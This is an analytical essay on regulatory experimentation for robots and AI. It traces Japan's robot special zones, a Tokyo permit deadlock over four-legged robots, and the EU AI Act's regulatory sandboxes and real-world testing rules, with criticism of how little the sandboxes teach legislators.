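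The Tokyo police asked what kind of vehicle a four-legged robot was. The regional transport office replied that it was not a vehicle and asked the institute to propose a category. The institute proposed treating it like a small delivery robot, but the office answered that it could not decide because there was no precedent. Because the four-legged robots had no category, the police would not give a permit unless the organisers kept them apart from pedestrians. As Sasaki said, no rule prohibited the test, but nobody knew how to decide. The 16 wheeled robots made more than 100 runs in six months, while the four-legged ones were left out.

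Takanishi's laboratory had met much the same problem in 2003, which shows how long a deadlock can last even in a country with special zones. The police had reason to be cautious. In February 2024 a team had tested Spot, a four-legged robot made by the American company Boston Dynamics, at an airport near Nagoya. Spot's manual assumed that it would work in a restricted area, with nobody nearby when it moved on its own. The testers therefore surrounded it with ropes, or separated it from the public with cones and bars. But testing a robot this way provides little evidence of how it behaves among people, which Sasaki wanted to find out. A police official replied that testers could proceed in stages, starting with separation and moving to shared pavements once they had objective evidence of safety. This seems reasonable, provided the police say what evidence they would accept.

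For the robots that do get permits, the conditions are now more detailed than those of 2003. The National Police Agency's *Handling of Public-Road Tests of Pavement Robots* (2026) sets out the main ones:

- a permit normally lasts no more than six months;
- the robot must have an emergency stop, and the testers must first try it out away from public roads;
- a police officer or police employee must check the robot on the road before it runs autonomously or out of the operator's sight;
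- the testers must have insurance or some other means of paying compensation;
- after an accident they must stop the test, including other robots that might have the same fault, and keep the operating records.

The last condition resembles the recorder that Weng and colleagues proposed, though there is no evidence that the police took the idea from them. The insurance condition ensures that someone can pay, but it does not determine what a fair premium would be.

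Kitakyushu, one of the two cities in the original zone, now sees the permit itself as the obstacle. In May 2026 the city asked the government to allow tests of humanoid and animal-shaped robots on public roads without a permit. In a July 2026 draft on reforms using the special zones, the Cabinet Office promised only to clarify the criteria for walking robots by the end of the year, while keeping the permit. Izumi Hayashi, a member of the Regulatory Reform Council's working group, had warned that if the criteria covered only legs, a snake-like robot would meet the same problem. She asked for criteria that do not depend on how a robot moves. Her point is probably the most useful lesson from the Tokyo trial, which the police had refused to allow on ordinary terms.

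Japan is still creating zones. The same draft proposes testing personal mobility vehicles in Tsukuba at up to 10 kilometres an hour without a safety attendant. In September 2026, Jiji Press reported that the government had decided to make 19 municipalities in the Tokachi region of Hokkaido special zones for farming with AI. The zones will have simpler procedures for robot tractors on public roads, where someone must currently be on board. The ministries intend to design the special tractor rules during the road tests and reach a conclusion early. An early decision should help farmers who are short of workers, but it would leave less time for the tests to influence the rules.

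## From special zones to the EU's AI sandboxes

In *RoboPrivacy and the Law as “Meta-Technology”* (2018), Pagallo described the Tokku, Japan's special zones for testing robots, and added that some EU member states had "already followed suit". The EU has since required every member state to provide a regulatory sandbox for AI. Legal scholars have connected these sandboxes to the Tokku, but the documents trace the EU's legislation to existing sandboxes, which began in finance, and to a Council initiative under Germany's presidency.

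### European tests and the 2017 resolution

Pagallo, Casanovas and Madelin (2019), in *The middle-out approach*, gave three European examples. In 2016 Sweden sponsored what was then the world's first large-scale pilot project for self-driving cars. Germany allowed tests of cars with various levels of automation on its motorways. And in January 2019 the first special zone for testing drones in open surroundings started in Antwerp. (The paper puts it in the city's "roundabouts", while another 2019 report with Pagallo as first author puts it in the harbour, which seems more likely.)

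The authors cite no evidence that Japan influenced any of these governments. Any country that wants to test self-driving cars eventually has to allow them on roads, so the resemblance could have arisen without Japan's influence.

Germany also offers a better example for Pagallo's argument than the motorway tests. Its Passenger Transport Act has an experimentation clause under which licensing authorities can exempt new kinds of transport from the Act, case by case, for up to four years. Companies used it for on-demand services and for ride pooling, in which passengers going the same way share a vehicle. In August 2021 parliament amended the Act to allow both as regular services, and extended the maximum test period to five years. According to the European Commission's *Policymaking embraces innovation* (2022), a record of a seminar held that March, Konstantin Kolloge of the German economy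 ministry said the tests had helped to create the general rules. These were tests of transport services rather than robots, but what began as an exception became a permanent primary rule. Kolloge also admitted that conditions varied widely between authorities and that Germany had no structured way of passing on what they learned.

The European Parliament came close to the idea of a special zone in its February 2017 resolution, which also raised the possibility of electronic persons. Parliament asked the Commission to draw up common criteria for member states to use in choosing areas where they would allow robot experiments. These areas would resemble the Tokku more than the later sandboxes do, because they are physical places. But Parliament wanted them to comply with the precautionary principle, which Pagallo sees as an obstacle to testing. Pagallo and his co-authors mention the resolution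 only in a list of European contributions to the debate on AI, and don't connect it with the Japanese zones.

### The Tokku in European proposals

The 2019 paper included the zones in a general model for governing AI. Pagallo and his two co-authors wanted a "middle-out approach", between state command and self-regulation. Their main example is the EU's data protection law, which sets the principles but lets companies decide how to meet them, provided they can prove that they do. They doubted that this would work for AI as a whole, because there was no agreed list of principles to enforce, AI raises problems unrelated to personal data, and cars, drones and financial services already have their own rules. They preferred rules that authorities can adjust as they learn, and they counted the Tokku and the European tests among these. But the passage on zones is short and doesn't explain who in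 Europe would designate one or which laws would be relaxed inside it.

The other 2019 report, AI4People's *On Good AI Governance*, was aimed more directly at policymakers. The forum behind it included the Commission, the European Parliament, companies and civil society groups. Pagallo chaired the forum's scientific committee and is the first of the report's ten authors. They recommended 14 actions that governments and businesses could take immediately, including bringing scientists and the public together in "legally deregulated special zones, or living labs". They classed this as a bottom-up measure, which is odd because a zone can't exist until a government makes an exception to the law.

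The report ends with a toolbox of 11 instruments. The fifth is the regulatory sandbox, whose one-sentence entry covers both financial experiments and the Tokku. This entry is the clearest link between Pagallo's idea and the vocabulary that the EU later adopted. But the report also cites the financial sandboxes of the United Kingdom and Singapore, so its authors seem to have taken an established term from finance and extended it to the Japanese zones. The entry treats both the financial experiments and the zones as deregulated, although a sandbox need not suspend any rule.

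AI4People claimed some influence on the EU. According to the report, the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI adopted the forum's ethical guidelines in a draft of December 2018. That claim concerns ethical principles, and the draft came out the year before the toolbox. Commission officials could have learned about the Tokku through the Commission's part in the forum, but there is no evidence that they did.

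The most concrete proposal for Europe came in 2019 from the Italian legal scholar Elettra Stradella, in *La regolazione della Robotica e dell’Intelligenza artificiale*. She writes that Japan's experience with the Tokku can be exported, relies on Weng and colleagues for the details, and cites Pagallo on American self-driving car laws. She also notes that Europe has its own tradition of legal experiments. Since 2003 the French constitution has provided for temporary experimental laws, which the legislature later decides whether to keep, change or drop.

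Stradella suggested something like enhanced cooperation, the procedure that lets a group of EU states go ahead without the others. Willing states would test different rules on robots and AI, then assess how the rules affected technological and social development and how many legal disputes they caused. A European authority would write guidelines, monitor the results and identify the best practices, which the EU could spread through recommendations or common legislation.

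This is a better experiment than a single zone because the comparison is planned in advance and disputes provide evidence about the rules as well as the robots. The results would still be hard to interpret, since Italians and Swedes may go to court at different rates for reasons unrelated to robots. Each country would at least need figures from before the change.

### The financial sandbox and the Council conclusions

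*AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, traces the sandbox to British regulation of financial technology in 2016. Studies suggest that such schemes reduced legal uncertainty and increased venture investment in the sector. The idea then spread to energy, transport, telecommunications and health. By March 2022 ten EU member states were running financial sandboxes, and Parliament had been calling for sandboxes in its resolutions since 2019.

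The Council adopted its conclusions on sandboxes and experimentation clauses on 16 November 2020, while Germany held the presidency. Five months later the Commission proposed the AI Act, which included sandboxes. Yordanka Ivanova, a Commission official, explained their origin at the March 2022 seminar. In her slides, she referred to the Council's conclusions and described the AI sandboxes as "inspired by the success of existing regulatory sandboxes". Kolloge, in his slides, listed support for drafting the AI sandboxes among his ministry's activities. Neither set of slides mentions Pagallo or Japan.

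An indirect influence through AI4People is still possible. But the Commission's own explanation is sufficient without it, and the case for a Japanese origin is based on resemblance.

### How an AI Act sandbox works

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include AI for certain sensitive uses, such as law enforcement, and AI that performs safety functions in some regulated products. Suppose a company wants to use a sandbox to test software it has developed to help a delivery robot recognise pedestrians.

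Under Article 57 of the EU AI Act, each member state must ensure that its authorities set up at least one national sandbox. The authorities can set one up jointly with other countries or join an existing one, and regions and cities may add their own. The AI Office, the Commission's body for AI, may also run one for the systems it supervises.

To enter a sandbox, a company applies to the national authority. Article 58 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to write common rules that open the sandboxes to any provider who meets fair and transparent criteria. The authority must answer within three months. Access is free for small firms, though they may have to cover exceptional costs.

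The company and the authority then agree on a plan that sets out the aims, conditions, timetable and methods. During the test, the authority advises the company on risks and on how to comply with the law. If it finds a significant risk that the company cannot effectively reduce, it can stop the test.

At the end, the authority writes an exit report on the company's activities and their results. The company can use this report to show that its system complies with the Act. The bodies that check compliance must take the report "positively into account" and speed up their assessment to a reasonable extent. The public can see the report only if both the company and the authority agree.

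A company that keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith is safe from administrative fines under the Act. It is also safe from fines under other laws if the authorities responsible for those laws took part in the supervision and gave guidance. This protection doesn't cover compensation, so if the robot injures a pedestrian during the test, the company is liable under ordinary law.

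In her slides on the 2021 proposal, Ivanova wrote that there is "no derogation" from the Act's requirements, though authorities have some discretion in applying them to a particular project. She did mention a special regime for reusing personal data. The EU's sandboxes therefore differ from the Fukuoka zone more in what a test can change than in liability.

| | Fukuoka zone | AI Act sandbox |
|---|---|---|
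| Unit | A place: two whole cities, with a permit for each road test | A project, under an agreed plan |
| Duties lifted | Easier access to road permits; traffic rules still applied as far as possible | None of the Act's requirements for AI systems, but no fines for firms that follow the plan and guidance |
| Supervisor | Local police, after the Cabinet Office approved the zone | The national authority for AI, with others where their laws apply |
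| Liability for damage | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| How lessons reach the legislator | The government could extend the exception nationwide, as it did in 2006 | Public annual reports, which may recommend revising the Act |

The sandbox, like the Fukuoka zone, therefore cannot be used to test Pagallo's claim that strict liability discourages experiments. It also would not lift a national ban on robots on pavements.

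### Testing in real-world conditions

A sandbox plan can include tests in real-world conditions, but companies may also run such tests outside a sandbox. Under Article 60 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system sends a testing plan to the national authority that monitors the market. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the provider may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules out tacit approval. The test can last up to six months and can be extended by another six.

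This route originally covered only the sensitive uses listed in an annex to the Act. In July 2026 the EU extended it to some regulated products through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment also added Article 60a to the Act, which covers products with separate safety legislation, such as motor vehicles and aircraft. A member state that wants to allow tests of these products must adopt a national framework and notify the Commission. Its authorities must then remove practical obstacles to the tests, including procedural rules on access to public infrastructure.

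Article 60a is the Act's closest equivalent to a Tokku. Takanishi's laboratory faced an obstacle of this kind in Fukuoka. The testing plan must define the geographical area of the test, although the state need not designate a permanent zone. But the stated purpose of testing is to check whether a system meets the Act's existing requirements, whereas Pagallo wants tests to help lawmakers choose the requirements.

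The article also leaves unclear how much freedom testers have. Tests have to comply with the legislation on the product, but that legislation may not prevent the article from applying "to the extent necessary to enable the testing". Lawyers could read this as permission to set aside a vehicle rule that makes a test impossible, or as something much narrower.

### Criticism of the sandboxes

One criticism is that the sandboxes give companies too little freedom to depart from the law. Kolloge justified sandboxes in general by pointing out that innovations often don't fully comply with existing rules. If a company must comply with the AI Act throughout, the test can't show what would happen under a different Act.

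Defenders of the sandboxes can reply that the Act's requirements protect people's safety and rights, and that many companies mainly want to know what the law expects of them. A start-up unsure how accurate its system must be may find advice more useful than an exemption. This is a good argument for the sandboxes' value to start-ups, but defenders who make it concede that the sandboxes are not experiments with the Act's rules.

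Companies may also see little reason to join. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, names attractiveness to providers as one of three challenges, along with capacity and coordination. Participation is voluntary, and companies that join must show an unfinished product to an authority that keeps its powers to act against them. The World Bank warned in a study of financial sandboxes that administrative burdens and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits. The EU's sandboxes do offer free access for small firms, protection from fines and help with later approval. These advantages matter most when the high-risk rules are about to apply, and the EU has just postponed those rules. A company that only wants a field test may prefer the 30-day procedure outside the sandbox.

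The third problem is uneven capacity. Marcelin warns that some national authorities may have more resources than others and that companies might choose the less strict sandboxes. The Act obliges member states to provide enough resources, and the common rules should narrow the differences. Those rules must also ensure that participation in one country's sandbox has the same legal effects throughout the EU. This saves companies from repeating the process, but it also makes a lenient sandbox more attractive.

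Supporters of competitive federalism might welcome some of this variety, because comparing countries could show which approach works best. The Act treats fragmentation as something to avoid, which is reasonable for a single market but leaves fewer approaches to compare.

The criticism most relevant to Pagallo is that sandboxes may help firms comply without teaching legislators anything. Article 57 lists "evidence-based regulatory learning" among the aims. National authorities must publish yearly reports covering incidents and lessons, which may include recommended changes to the Act. The Commission must take these reports into account "where appropriate". This is a firmer commitment than the Fukuoka authorities made, but national authorities can still learn how to apply the Act's requirements without asking whether those requirements are good ones.

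Italy has a stronger mechanism in its general law on experiments. According to a participant in the 2022 seminar, the government has 90 days after a positive report on an experiment to promote the rules needed to allow the activity at full scale. This deadline forces a decision only after a successful test, though a failed one may also show that a rule needs changing.

*Testbed Europe* (2026), published on the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, raises the opposite worry, that the AI Act is less stable because it is a space for "perpetual experimentation". Companies that enter a sandbox for legal certainty may not want the law to change each time an authority learns something.

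### The position in late 2026

Member states had until 2 August 2026 to open their sandboxes, but the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. The extended rules on real-world testing have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. The transport partnership ERTICO, in *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, expects the EU-level sandbox in 2027.

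The Commission published a draft of the common rules in December 2025 and took comments until 13 January 2026. It had not adopted them by April, when Marcelin pointed out that member states were having to design their sandboxes without guidance. The July amendment then required the rules to cover the governance of the sandboxes as well.

In August 2025 Ahern found only one national AI sandbox in operation, Spain's. Five countries were setting theirs up, four had announced plans and 16 had said nothing. Spain's sandbox opened that year with 12 high-risk systems. In December the country's AI authority, AESIA, published guidelines based on the experience, meant to help with implementing and complying with the Act. The guidelines are useful to companies, but they are not evidence about whether the Act's requirements are right.

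The EU revised the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus. Its recitals say that delays in setting technical standards and establishing national enforcement structures had made compliance more burdensome than expected, and that consultations had shown a need for further measures to make the Act clearer and easier to follow. They do not cite sandbox results as a reason for the changes.

The timetable will make it difficult for sandboxes to influence the first version of the high-risk rules. If a sandbox opens on the new deadline, its first annual report will be due in August 2028. By then the rules for the listed uses will have been in force for eight months, and those for AI in products will be starting to apply. Spain could report sooner.

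On 9 September 2026 the Commission proposed a Council recommendation on regulatory sandboxes, which looks beyond AI, alongside a European Innovation Act. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. If he is right, it is closer than the AI Act's sandboxes to Pagallo's aim of using tests to choose rules, but governments would be free to ignore the recommendation.
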